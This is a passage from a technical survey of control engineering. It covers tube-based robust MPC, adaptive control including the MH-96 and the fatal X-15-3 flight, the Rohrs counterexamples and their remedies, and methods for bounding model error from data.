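If the designer assumes a bound of 0.1 but the disturbance can reach 0.15, the tube's true half-width is 0.3, and a plan resting at 0.8 allows the real state to reach 1.1. A steady disturbance of 0.15 takes x to 0.95 after one step and 1.025 after two. The worst-case violation grows by 0.02 for every 0.01 of error in the bound, but the planning fails abruptly. At 1.025, Mayne, Seron and Raković's optimiser has no solution, because no allowed plan starts within 0.2 of the real state. Rawlings and colleagues therefore warn that a plant may also need fault detection and a recovery procedure.

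A very cautious disturbance bound restricts what the controller can do. With a bound of 0.5, the feedback u = −0.5x still keeps |x| within 1, but the only plan left is to stay at zero, so the controller can't move the plant to any other target. The designer therefore needs a good estimate of the bound.

### Errors in the model

A tube designed for disturbances doesn't automatically cover errors in the model. If the actuator may be up to 10 percent stronger or weaker than modeled, the planned input v can add an error of up to 0.1|v|, and the feedback may leave 55 percent of the previous error instead of 50. Because a wider tube also leaves less input for the plan, the designer has to solve for the tube's width and the limit on the planned input together. The half-width comes to 0.3 and the planned input must stay within 0.35, exactly as if the bound on w had risen to 0.15. The actuator error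 scales with the input, so a half-width of about 0.22 is enough when the plan is at rest, and a tube of fixed width is wider there than it needs to be.

Unmodeled dynamics are more dangerous. On this model, a stronger feedback of −1 on the error looks strictly better, because it halves the tube's half-width to 0.1 and uses no more input. But if the actuator responds one step late, the error under this feedback oscillates without dying away, even with no disturbance. The feedback of −0.5 stays stable, but its true half-width rises from 0.2 to 0.33, so the real state can reach 1.13 even though w never exceeds 0.1.

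Some controllers narrow the range of possible values for uncertain parameters as measurements arrive. *Robust adaptive NMPC using ellipsoidal tubes* (2026) does this for nonlinear plants, and its average time per iteration rose from 0.05 to 11 seconds as the test problems grew. If the sensors don't measure the full state, the controller also has to allow for errors in its estimate of the state. *Adaptive Output Feedback MPC with Guaranteed Stability and Robustness* (2025) uses an inner tube for the estimated state and an outer one for the real state. Each step took 0.93 seconds to compute, after three minutes of preparation.

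### Probabilities and scenarios

*Stochastic* MPC requires only that the state stay within its limits with, say, 95 percent probability. The extra room this gives the plan depends on the distribution of the disturbances. If w in the scalar example is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, independently at each step, the long-run error is spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, and the plan can go up to 0.82 instead of 0.8. If w is instead spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, large errors are rarer and the plan can go up to about 0.89.

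Both calculations assume that disturbances are independent from one time step to the next. A steady wind that holds w at 0.1 pushes the error to 0.2 and keeps it there, so a plan at 0.89 would violate the limit for as long as the wind lasts. Rawlings and colleagues also advise against treating actuator limits as probabilistic, since a valve can't exceed its limit even occasionally. They add that all practical versions so far seem to require a bounded disturbance.

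*Scenario* methods replace the distribution with samples. *Parallel-in-Time Nonlinear Optimal Control via GPU-native Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) tests one on a simulated quadrotor that flies through a random crosswind. At each step, the controller plans 30 steps ahead for each of 15 possible disturbances. The plans must share the same first input, because the controller doesn't yet know which disturbance it faces, but they may differ afterwards. Planning took about 200 milliseconds per step. The method is somewhat optimistic, because each plan assumes that the controller will know which disturbance it faces after the first step.

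Sampling can also replace the proof that a tube is wide enough. The 2025 paper *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* estimates its tube from random simulations and uses the tube to generate training data for a neural network that imitates the controller. It describes the tube as containing every trajectory for every allowed disturbance, but simulations can show this only for the disturbances sampled.

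### Tubes that change with the plan

Since the right width depends on the plan, many recent methods optimise the two together. The simplest change only the tube's size, while others also change its shape, which gives the plan more room but takes longer to compute. In *Efficient Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC via Variables Restriction and Template Selection* (2025), a fully adjustable tube for a quadrotor model with ten states took 334 milliseconds on average. The model's time step is 100 milliseconds, so this version was too slow to control the quadrotor in real time.

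The tube's representation also affects how large a system the method can handle. *Zonotope-Based Elastic Tube Model Predictive Control* (2025) compares two representations on a chain of coupled springs. General polyhedra, described by their flat faces, failed once the chain reached about three springs, or six states. *Zonotopes*, which are sums of line segments, worked for all sizes tested, up to 20 states.

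For nonlinear plants, the tube's width affects the model error itself. If a controller linearises the plant around its plan, the linearisation error grows roughly as the square of the distance from the plan. Take x⁺ = x + x² + u + w with the plan at zero and the feedback u = −0.5x. The half-width s must satisfy

s ≥ 0.5s + s² + (the bound on w).

A disturbance bound of 0.05 gives a tube half-width of 0.14, compared with 0.1 without the x² term. At a bound of 0.0625 the half-width is 0.25, and for any larger bound no finite tube exists. A constant disturbance of 0.07 does make x grow without limit under this feedback, so the lack of a finite tube is not just due to conservatism in the method.

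Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger (2025), in *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback*, optimise the plan, the feedback and a bound on the linearisation error together. They prove that the plant stays within its limits, that a plan always exists and that the loop is input-to-state stable. Their main test is a simulated rocket landing with 17 states. Planning 15 steps ahead took 20 milliseconds on a laptop, within the 50-millisecond time step. The rocket landed within all its limits, whereas a standard controller that only penalised violations broke several and oscillated.

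However, Leeman and colleagues gave up part of the guarantee to reach this speed without a special design for the rocket, because they left out the bound on the linearisation error and the terminal set. They tested the complete method on a pole on a cart, using a general-purpose solver that they call extremely slow. Computing time for the rocket also rose to 134 milliseconds with a 40-step horizon. The main optimisation alone took 2.8 seconds for ten steps on a processor built for spacecraft.

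*Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC for Difference-of-Convex Nonlinear Systems* (2026) keeps recursive feasibility for a narrower class of plants, whose equations are differences of convex functions. The controller solves only one convex problem per step.

Other methods start from recorded data instead of a known model. *Tube-Based Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2026) builds a tube that covers every linear model consistent with noisy measurements. In its example, the cost was 0.06 percent higher than for a controller that knew the true model, and each step took 0.30 seconds instead of 0.10. *From Data to Safe Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) fits the tube's size to the errors in simulated flights. In simulation, a quadrotor using this tube stayed inside it and avoided an obstacle.

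### A test on a walking robot

Fang and Chou (2026), in *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds*, ran a controller of this kind on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Their model has 61 states and 12 inputs, compared with eight states in the largest Lyapunov proof in the last section. The controller runs many of its calculations in parallel on a graphics processor and updates its plan 50 times a second.

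In the first experiment, the robot used only the nominal planner and walked between two obstacles without touching either. The controller planned 25 time steps (half a second) ahead, which took 16 milliseconds on average. The second experiment added the tube, assuming a disturbance size of 0.02 in the model's units. The robot walked around one obstacle and stayed inside its tube throughout.

Fang and Chou also compared robust and ordinary MPC on a simulated quadrotor. Ordinary MPC hit an obstacle in 6 of 31 runs, while the robust version never did. The robust calculations added only about 3 percent to the computing time. Zero collisions in 31 runs would be fairly likely even if the true collision rate were several percent, so the evidence for safety comes mainly from the tube calculation.

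That calculation does not fully cover the real robot, because Fang and Chou don't formally bound the linearisation error. They note that including such a bound would make the controller more conservative. To keep up with the robot, the controller also performs only one round of optimisation per step and corrects the remaining error in the next. The robot stayed safe in the walking experiments, which show that tube-based control is now fast enough for a complex machine, but its safety was not proved.

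## Adaptive control, the X-15 crash and the Rohrs counterexamples

A tube has to be wide enough for every plant in the uncertainty set, even though the controller runs only one of them. *Adaptive control* is meant to avoid this conservatism by retuning the controller during operation, as measurements reveal how the actual plant behaves. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes *direct* adaptation, which changes the controller's parameters directly, from *indirect* adaptation, which estimates the plant's parameters and redesigns the controller from them.

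The idea appealed to aircraft designers early on. The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, flew both in air so thin that its control surfaces had almost no effect and at dynamic pressures of about 90,000 newtons per square metre. A gain that suits one condition is far too low or too high for the other.

### The X-15's adaptive controller

Only the third aircraft, X-15-3, carried the adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96. It compared the aircraft's rotation with that of a reference model and multiplied the difference by a variable gain. According to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, a filter picked out the part of the controller's output near 0.5 Hz, where they expect instability to appear first. If that part exceeded a threshold, the gain fell; otherwise it rose. The gain therefore climbed until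 the loop was close to oscillating, and stayed there.

This method needs hardly any model of the aircraft, but it finds the gain margin by raising the gain until no margin is left. Pilots generally rated X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with conventional controllers, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* records that engineers had encountered problems with actuator rate limits and structural resonance before the controller first flew.

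### The loss of X-15-3

On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took X-15-3 on its 65th flight. The aircraft carried a probe in its right wingtip pod that nobody had operated at high altitude before. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | A B-52 releases the X-15 at 45,000 feet, with all systems normal. |
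| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet the probe's motor drive begins to arc and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system until 10:33:53. |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument malfunction lights. |
| 10:31:40 | Adams starts a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre and banks too far. The nose begins to drift slowly to the right. |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged. |
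| 10:32:51 | Ground control puts the aircraft at its peak, about 261,000 feet. |
| 10:33:05 | Adams takes direct control of the thrusters but leaves the MH-96 engaged. |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin. |
| 10:34:30 | After three turns the aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive. |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 loop starts to oscillate, and the control surfaces swing to their stops at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. |
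| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up. |

The crash killed Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only flight accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

### Two explanations

Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft with a reconstruction of the MH-96. They modeled the electrical fault as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its path near the peak and entered a spinning dive, and the adaptive gain went into a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation. Two events didn't match the real flight. The wing-rocking was not excessive, and the simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin, probably because the simulation had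 no equivalent of the pilot's recovery technique.

Dydek and colleagues conclude that the fault moved the aircraft's dynamics too far from those the designers had assumed, so the MH-96 could not find adequate gains. They then replaced it with a modern adaptive controller that had a stability proof and was built on an LQR-type design for ten flight conditions. In simulation, this controller completed the flight with the same fault. They say that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe with it, but that is far more than one simulated fault can show, especially since the fault was a loss of actuator effectiveness, which the new controller was designed to handle. Their journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), says more cautiously that the interplay between controller and aircraft "might have led to" the crash.

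NASA's 2014 review started from the electrical fault. A high-voltage part in the probe's commercial motor had arced in thin air (NASA, 2015), though the probe had caused no trouble on earlier flights at lower altitude. Barshi and colleagues, who took part in the review, name two causes: managers had not required tests of the experiment in its operating environment, and neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams to the possible control problems. They think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it when the malfunctions appeared.

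The oscillation came later, but it produced the loads that broke the aircraft. According to NASA, engineers had considered such an oscillation within the flight control system harmless, but combined with the other failures it helped cause the accident. The control surfaces were moving at their top speed. As with the Gripen, a rate limit matters most when the movements are large, so a loop that is stable for small movements can still sustain a large oscillation.

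A linear analysis can't reveal this, because its result doesn't depend on the size of the signal. The NASA team used a *describing function*, which replaces the nonlinear part with its amplification and lag for a sine wave of a given size, and repeated the stability analysis for each size. Orr told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the problem.

The timeline favours NASA's account. Adams reported the spin 36 seconds before the limit cycle began, so the limit cycle can't explain the spin. The 80 percent loss of effectiveness is a hypothesis that reproduces much of the flight, whereas Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, worked from reconstructed flight data. They still list two features of the MH-96 as contributing factors: its known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain, and the design of its adaptive gain, which allowed a failure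 in the controller to interfere with the pilot's control. They think disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented the oscillation.

The two accounts also suggest different remedies. If Dydek and colleagues are right, a quantity already in the model changed too much, and a better adaptive law could have handled the change. In NASA's account, the trouble began when an experiment's motor affected the flight controls through a path that no model of the aircraft's motion would contain, so a proof that allows only for unknown parameters does not cover it.

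### The stability proofs of 1980

The MH-96 had no stability proof, and researchers spent much of the 1970s looking for adaptive controllers that did. A small example shows what they achieved. Let the plant be

dx/dt = ax + u

with a completely unknown, and let

u = −kx, dk/dt = x².

The gain k rises as long as x is not zero. Take V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/2. Then

dV/dt = (a − k)x² + (k − a − 1)x² = −x²,

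so x dies away and k settles, whatever a is. The designer can't calculate V without knowing a, but the proof only needs V to exist. None of the robust methods described so far offers this, since they all need a bound on the unknown parameter. The controller doesn't have to discover a, either. It only has to reach some k that is large enough.

In return, the proofs required strong assumptions about the form of the plant. One was that the designer knows the plant's *relative degree*, the number of its poles minus the number of its zeros. This number determines how fast the response falls off at high frequency and how far it lags there, a quarter-cycle for each unit. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) singles out this assumption as unrealistic. Every lag the model omits makes the plant's relative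 degree higher than the model's, so on a real machine the assumption is practically always false. The designer also has to know an upper limit on the number of poles and, according to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), the sign of the plant's leading coefficient, which determines the direction in which the controller should push.

### A plant with two ignored poles

Rohrs and colleagues showed how badly this can end. (Gunter Stein, whose analysis of the X-29 appeared earlier, was one of them.) Their designer believes that the plant is 2/(s + 1) and wants the loop to behave like the reference model 3/(s + 3). The real plant is

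2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The second factor adds poles at −15 ± 2j. They are well damped and much faster than the modeled pole, so most engineers would neglect them. The controller is

u = k₁y + k₂r

where y is the measured output and r the command. With e as the difference between y and the reference model's output, the parameters follow

dk₁/dt = −ye, dk₂/dt = −re.

On the nominal model, the gains k₁ = −1 and k₂ = 1.5 match the reference model exactly, and any fixed k₁ below 0.5 keeps the loop stable. On the real plant, stability also requires k₁ to stay above −17.

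The adaptation multiplies the error by a signal, integrates the product, and multiplies the result by the same signal. Suppose that both the error and the signal are sin t. Their product averages ½, so its integral grows as t/2, and the output is a sine wave with that growing amplitude. After 1,000 seconds, the output is about 500 times as large as the error. Because this ratio grows without limit, the operation has infinite gain, and no small-gain argument can prove that a loop containing it is stable.

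The 1980 proofs relied on passivity instead. The adaptation is passive at any gain, so the loop is stable if the rest of the loop never lags by more than a quarter-cycle. A designer who knows the relative degree can arrange this. With the two ignored poles included and k₁ at its starting value of −0.65, the lag passes a quarter-cycle at 4.1 rad/s and reaches half a cycle at 16.1 rad/s.

Instability can then develop in two ways. In the first, a sine wave at 16.1 rad/s comes back inverted, and the minus sign in the adaptation inverts it again, so the wave reinforces itself. The adaptation amplifies it more and more until the loop fails. This can happen while k₁ and k₂ are still at values that would be stable if held fixed. The second can happen at any frequency. If a disturbance keeps the error from vanishing, the integral keeps growing, and the parameters change until they leave the stable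 range. Engineers call this *parameter drift*.

The simulations confirmed both.

| Command | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | stays stable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, k₁ drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | output seems to settle, k₁ drifts, then unstable |

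At 8 rad/s the loop lags by only 133 degrees, so the second run remains stable. A disturbance at the same frequency causes instability because the command is then constant and nothing stops the drift. None of the algorithms that Rohrs and colleagues tried with a constant command could counter this drift at any frequency, which they called the most disconcerting part of their analysis.

The last run can be worked out by hand. With a constant disturbance d and no command, the measured output settles at d/(1 − 2k₁), and k₁ falls at a rate equal to the square of that output. For d = 3, k₁ passes −17 after about 800 seconds. Over that time the measured output shrinks from 1.3 to 0.09, so an operator would see the control improving until the failure. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, so a disturbance of 0.3 takes about 22 hours, and a short test would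 miss the problem.

An earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), concluded that existing adaptive control algorithms could not be considered serious practical alternatives to other methods. The 1985 paper softened that conclusion, accepting the algorithms where engineers could guarantee stability in another way, for example by switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

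### Åström's reply

In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström thought that the infinite-gain argument missed part of the explanation. A constant command carries too little information to determine two parameters. In Rohrs's example, every pair with k₂ = 0.5 − k₁ makes the steady output equal the command. Both (−1, 1.5) and (−20, 20.5) do this, but the second is unstable on the real plant. The steady error is zero everywhere on this line, so any disturbance can push the parameters along it.

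A sine wave of low enough frequency would determine both parameters, if it were large enough to outweigh the disturbances. This requirement is called *persistent excitation*. Åström suggested monitoring the command and, when it is not informative enough, either adding a test signal or switching the adaptation off. He summarized this as "don't fit a model to bad data".

This explains the drift well, but Rohrs and colleagues point out that the destabilizing sine waves would count as sufficient excitation by the usual measure. For the remedy to work, the excitation has to lie at frequencies where the model is accurate, so the designer has to know where the model stops being accurate, much as with the weight W in H-infinity design. They warn that even then the tolerable model error may be extremely small.

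### Dead zones, leakage and projection

Other repairs change the adaptation law. A *dead zone* stops the adaptation while the error is small. In the run with the constant disturbance of 3, a dead zone of 0.1 halts k₁ at −14.5, where the loop is still stable. With a disturbance of 6, the error would not fall to 0.1 until k₁ reached −29.5, and the loop becomes unstable before then. The designer therefore needs a bound on the disturbance.

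*Leakage* continually pulls the parameters back towards zero or another chosen value. Adding the term −0.01k₁ to the law for k₁ stops the same drift at about −5.8. This needs no explicit bound, but the protection is limited, since a constant disturbance above about 14 still drives k₁ past −17. Leakage also reduces accuracy when there is no disturbance. In the example dx/dt = ax + u with a = 1, changing the law to dk/dt = x² − 0.01k makes the state settle at 0.1 or −0.1 instead of 0, because a nonzero error is needed to keep the gain from decaying.

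*Projection* keeps the adaptive parameters within fixed limits. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that projection keeps every signal bounded for a class of plants that includes Rohrs's, for any bounded command and any initial state of the plant. The limits must be wide enough to include the right parameter values for every plant the designer allows, but tight enough that the poles left out of the model can't destabilize the loop when a parameter reaches its limit.

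These two demands can conflict. One example uses Rohrs's ignored poles and reference model, with a modeled part dx/dt = ax + u, where the designer knows only that a lies between −A and A.

| A | The limit must be above | The limit must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 26.2 |
| 5 | 8 | 13.6 |
| 7 | 10 | 8.9 |

No limit works at A = 7. The more uncertain the designer is about the modeled part of the plant, the less unmodeled dynamics the controller can tolerate. The proof's remaining conditions narrow the choice of limit further. The proof guarantees only boundedness, which is much weaker than good tracking.

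Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2011, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, for plants with several states, all measured. Their condition is that the product of the bounds on the controller's parameters and a measure of the unmodeled dynamics must be small. They admit that for a delay at the plant's input, this essentially requires the uncertain plant to be stable without control.

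Projection can also restore a finite gain to the adaptive loop. *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) proves that, for one classical controller, the effect of the initial state decays exponentially and each disturbance adds a decaying contribution, as in a stable linear system. The small-gain theorem then gives a tolerance for unmodeled dynamics. The size of such a tolerance depends on the prior range. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) notes that an adaptive design from 1988 also had a finite gain, but the gain grew so fast with the parameter uncertainty that the design guaranteed only negligible robustness.

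### L1 adaptive control

L1 adaptive control, developed in the 2000s, adapts very quickly but passes the resulting control signal through a low-pass filter before it reaches the actuator. Its proponents argue that adaptation can then be fast without reducing robustness, because the filter keeps fast changes in the estimate from exciting the plant's high-frequency dynamics. In flight tests on a small unmanned aircraft, engineers injected artificial unmodeled dynamics based on Rohrs's example, and the loop stayed stable and predictable.

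Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, dispute that adaptation deserves the credit. Their argument is easy to follow with one state. Let the desired behaviour be dx/dt = −3x and the plant

dx/dt = −3x + u − θx

with θ unknown. The ideal input would be u = θx. The L1 controller instead filters its estimate of that input:

du/dt = −k(u − estimate of θx).

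Suppose that the estimate is perfect. The plant's equation gives u − θx = dx/dt + 3x, and substituting this into the controller gives

u = −kx − 3k ∫ x dt.

The unknown θ has canceled out, leaving a proportional-integral controller of the kind used for cruise control in the first section. An engineer could have built it without estimating anything. Ortega and Panteley prove that with an imperfect estimate, the L1 controller equals this fixed controller plus an error term that goes to zero if the signals stay bounded. If the fixed controller doesn't stabilize the plant, the L1 controller doesn't either.

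They therefore find the method's practical successes unsurprising, since such fixed controllers are robust and remove constant disturbances. Their proof covers linear plants with one input and a fully measured state. But they quote a paper in which L1 researchers say that these controllers approximate a non-adaptive linear one, so the two sides agree about much of the mathematics. The flight tests are good evidence that the loop is robust, but they don't show that adaptation made it so, because a well-chosen fixed controller might have passed them too.

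NASA cautiously brought adaptation back for its Space Launch System rocket. A fixed controller provides the main control, and the adaptive part raises the total gain when the tracking error is excessive and lowers it when undesirable frequencies appear. In 2013, engineers tested the software on an F/A-18 that imitated the rocket's motion over more than 100 trajectories. NASA describes the algorithm as simple, predictable and directly tied to classical stability margins.

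### Recent work

Parameter drift is still a practical problem. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) leaves the adaptation law unchanged and switches adaptation off once the vibration falls below a threshold, which is close to what Åström recommended. *Partial-State DADS Control for Matched Unmodeled Dynamics* (2025) combines a dead zone with extra nonlinear damping. Its guarantees are unusually strong, but they apply only to systems whose unmodeled dynamics act through the same channel as the input.

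Most newer guarantees rely on explicit assumptions about what the designer knows in advance. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) assumes that the unknown parameters lie in a known bounded set. *L1-DRAC* (2025), an L1 method for systems with random disturbances, allows the model error to grow without limit as the state grows, but the designer has to know a bound on how fast it grows. These controllers can perform better than a fixed one because they adjust within the assumed set.

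Neural networks can leave less of the plant unmodeled, but a more accurate model does not necessarily give a more robust controller. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a model error proportional to the size of the state and input, provided the proportion stays below a threshold. A deeper or wider network can reduce the error, but it can also make the model more sensitive to its inputs, which lowers the threshold. The paper leaves open how these two effects balance.

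## Where the error bounds come from

Every guarantee so far has required a number from outside the theory, such as the longest delay, the weight W or the largest disturbance. Waszak and Andrisani (1999), in *Uncertainty Modeling via Frequency Domain Model Validation*, observe that most of the robust control literature takes this number as given. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, wrote that there was no systematic theory for choosing it.

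### Physics, tests and convention

Some bounds come from physics. If a flight computer reads its sensors every 0.02 seconds and takes 0.01 seconds to compute a command, it never acts on a measurement more than 0.03 seconds old, and the weight 0.03s (where s is the Laplace variable) covers that delay. Bounds derived this way only cover effects that someone has thought of.

Other error bounds come from component tests. Suppose a manufacturer measures 50 actuators and finds gains between 0.93 and 1.08 times the nominal value. The next actuator from the same production line has a 2 in 51 chance, about 4 percent, of falling outside that range, because each of the 51 is equally likely to have the highest gain, and the same is true of the lowest. An engineer might assume an error of up to 15 percent to be safe, but the extra width is a judgement, since the tests don't show how far outside the range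 an actuator could be.

Engineers bound the error from unmodeled dynamics with a *frequency sweep*. They drive the plant with one sine wave after another, compare each response with the model's, and choose a frequency-dependent weight that lies above the measured errors. This doesn't require equations for the missing dynamics, but it measures the error only at the frequencies tested.

Suppose a structural vibration at 50 rad/s has a damping ratio of 0.005 and raises the relative error to 200 percent at its peak. The peak is only about 2 × 0.005 × 50 = 0.5 rad/s wide. If an engineer sweeps the frequency in steps of 2 rad/s and measures at 49 and 51 rad/s, the measured errors are only 48 and 49 percent. Doubling the larger figure for safety gives a bound of 98 percent, about half the true peak error. A controller with |T| = 0.9 at the peak frequency then passes the small-gain test, although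 |T| times the true error is 1.8 and the loop may be unstable.

Steps of 0.25 rad/s would show at least 89 percent of the peak. But the vibration builds up with a time constant of 4 seconds, so each measurement needs about 20 seconds, and a sweep up to 100 rad/s takes more than two hours. If the damping might be ten times lower, the steps must be ten times finer and each measurement ten times longer, so the sweep takes nine days.

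Where measurement is impractical, engineers fall back on convention, such as the military margins of 6 decibels and 45 degrees.

### What classical identification leaves out

Classical *system identification* fits a model's parameters to recorded inputs and outputs, usually by least squares, and gives a confidence interval for each parameter. The interval is valid if the true plant belongs to the class of models the engineer is fitting. The calculation therefore treats any difference between the model's output and the recorded output as random noise.

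Suppose that the true plant is

y(t) = u(t−1) + 0.3 u(t−2) + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the engineer fits y(t) = b u(t−1). With 10,000 random inputs of standard deviation 1, the estimate of b comes out close to 1, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±0.006. The model's real relative error is 30 percent at every frequency. More data would narrow the interval and leave the error as it is.

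Researchers have developed several methods that do address model error.

| Method | What the engineer supplies | Result | What the engineer must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-error modelling | A nominal model and recorded data | An estimate of the model error at each frequency, with a confidence band | A second model can represent the error, and the noise is unrelated to the input |
| Set-membership identification | Recorded data | Every model consistent with the data | The model has the right form, and the disturbance stays within a known bound |
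| Worst-case H-infinity identification | Noisy measurements of the frequency response | A nominal model and a limit on its error | Known limits on the plant's gain, its slowest decay and the noise |
| Model invalidation | A nominal model, its error and noise bounds, and recorded data | "Refuted" or "not refuted" | Nothing about the plant |

*Model-error modelling*, which Lennart Ljung proposed in the late 1990s, is closest to the classical approach. The engineer keeps the simple model and fits a more flexible one to its *residuals*, the part of the output that the simple model fails to predict. In the example, fitting the residuals to the last ten inputs gives a coefficient of 0.3 on u(t−2), accurate to about 0.002, and nine coefficients close to zero. The engineer can then set W slightly above 30 percent. But the second model can also be incomplete. The one in the example would miss much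 of a vibration that lasts longer than ten steps, as well as an error that appears only for large inputs.

### Every plant that fits the data

*Set-membership identification* discards only the models that could not have produced the data. Suppose an actuator's output is y = bu + w, where b is unknown and the disturbance w has a known bound. Each test then limits b to an interval.

| Input | Output | Possible b if \|w\| ≤ 0.1 | Possible b if \|w\| ≤ 0.05 |
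|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.95 to 1.15 | 1.00 to 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.03 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| 2 | 2.02 | 0.96 to 1.06 | 0.985 to 1.035 |
| All three tests | | 0.96 to 1.03 | none |

No value of b fits all three tests with a bound of 0.05, so that bound is too small. With a bound of 0.3, b could be anywhere between 0.86 and 1.16. If the actual disturbance never exceeds 0.1, no test will contradict the looser bound, and with inputs of size 1 the interval for b will never become narrower than 0.4.

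In *Beyond Bounded Noise*, Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for random noise that has no strict maximum, bounding its average power instead. The set of possible plants eventually becomes empty if the engineer assumes too little noise, and may never shrink to the true plant if the engineer assumes too much. Even with the right value, the set may shrink slowly. Their guaranteed limit on its size halves only when the amount of data increases sixteenfold.

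If the bound on the disturbance is strict and tight, the uncertainty set can shrink much faster. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* that, for several common kinds of random disturbance, the set shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of measurements, compared with 1/√T for the usual confidence regions. It shrinks faster because disturbances that almost reach the bound rule out the most plants. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a tight bound can be hard to know in practice, and offer a variant that learns a cautious one from the data.

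These results hold only if the disturbances are random. If w equals 0.05u, an actuator with b = 1 behaves exactly like an undisturbed one with b = 1.05, however long the test lasts. More generally, if inputs have size at most 1 and disturbances have size at most δ, two actuators whose gains differ by 2δ can produce identical data forever. *Fundamental limitations and Capabilities of Robust Identification and Adaptive Control* (Dahleh and Tsitsiklis, 1995) reports that even with endless data and the best input, the remaining set of possible plants is either 2δ across or infinitely large, depending on what the engineer knew about the plant beforehand.

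Reaching 2δ can also take impractically long. For a plant whose response to a single pulse lasts n steps, the test input must contain every pattern of n full-size positive and negative inputs, or its sign-reversed copy. For n = 30, that means about 540 million patterns, which take at least 62 days at 100 steps per second. Dahleh and Tsitsiklis proved that accepting a somewhat larger error doesn't stop the test length from growing exponentially with n. They concluded that the standard worst-case assumptions are too conservative to be practical and that some probability should be reintroduced.

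Worst-case identification from frequency measurements also needs prior limits. *Control oriented system identification* (Helmicki, Jacobson and Nett, 1991) requires a lower limit on how stable the plant is and upper limits on a gain and on the noise. The stability limit lets an engineer draw conclusions about frequencies between the measurements. If no vibration near 50 rad/s has a damping ratio below 0.005, every peak there is at least 0.5 rad/s wide, and measurements 0.25 rad/s apart can't miss one. If the damping ratio is really 0.0005, the measurements may show only 20 percent of the peak's height, and the computed error bound is wrong. *Worst case system identification in H∞* (Chen, Nett and Fan, 1995) later gave a way to check such prior limits, but the check can only build confidence that they are "not invalid".

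### Refuting and confirming a bound

Smith and Doyle take the bounds on model error and noise as given, and test whether any error and noise within them could have produced the recorded data exactly. Suppose the model predicts an output of size 1 at some frequency, and the instruments record 1.3 with the same phase. If the designer has allowed for 20 percent model error and noise of up to 0.05, the largest possible output is 1.25, so the data rule out the model with those bounds. If the noise can reach 0.1, the largest possible output is 1.3, and the data are consistent with the model.

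The test requires no assumption about the plant, because it compares only the model with the data. Smith and Doyle's version requires frequency-domain measurements and unknown signals with limited energy, which they call very restrictive for experiments. In 1994, Kameshwar Poolla and colleagues published a version for data sampled in time. In *Validating Uncertain Aircraft Simulation Models* (2013), Dorobantu says that such rigorous methods apply only to simple models, while statistical methods cover more cases but generally lack definite guarantees. He proposes a statistical comparison of aircraft models with flight data and connects it to standard robust control measures.

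A refutation doesn't show which assumption was wrong. The discrepancy of 0.3 could be noise, model error or both, and only model error can destabilize the loop. Further experiments can help separate the two. If the engineer doubles the input, a discrepancy caused by linear model error doubles to 0.6, while noise that doesn't depend on the input stays the same size.

Smith and Doyle write that it is "never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it". An experiment that nobody has run may still contradict the model, as with the cruise control. Dahleh and Tsitsiklis make the same point about worst-case identification. Despite its name, it can guarantee something about the actual plant from finite data only under assumptions about which plants are possible, and these assumptions cannot be verified in general.

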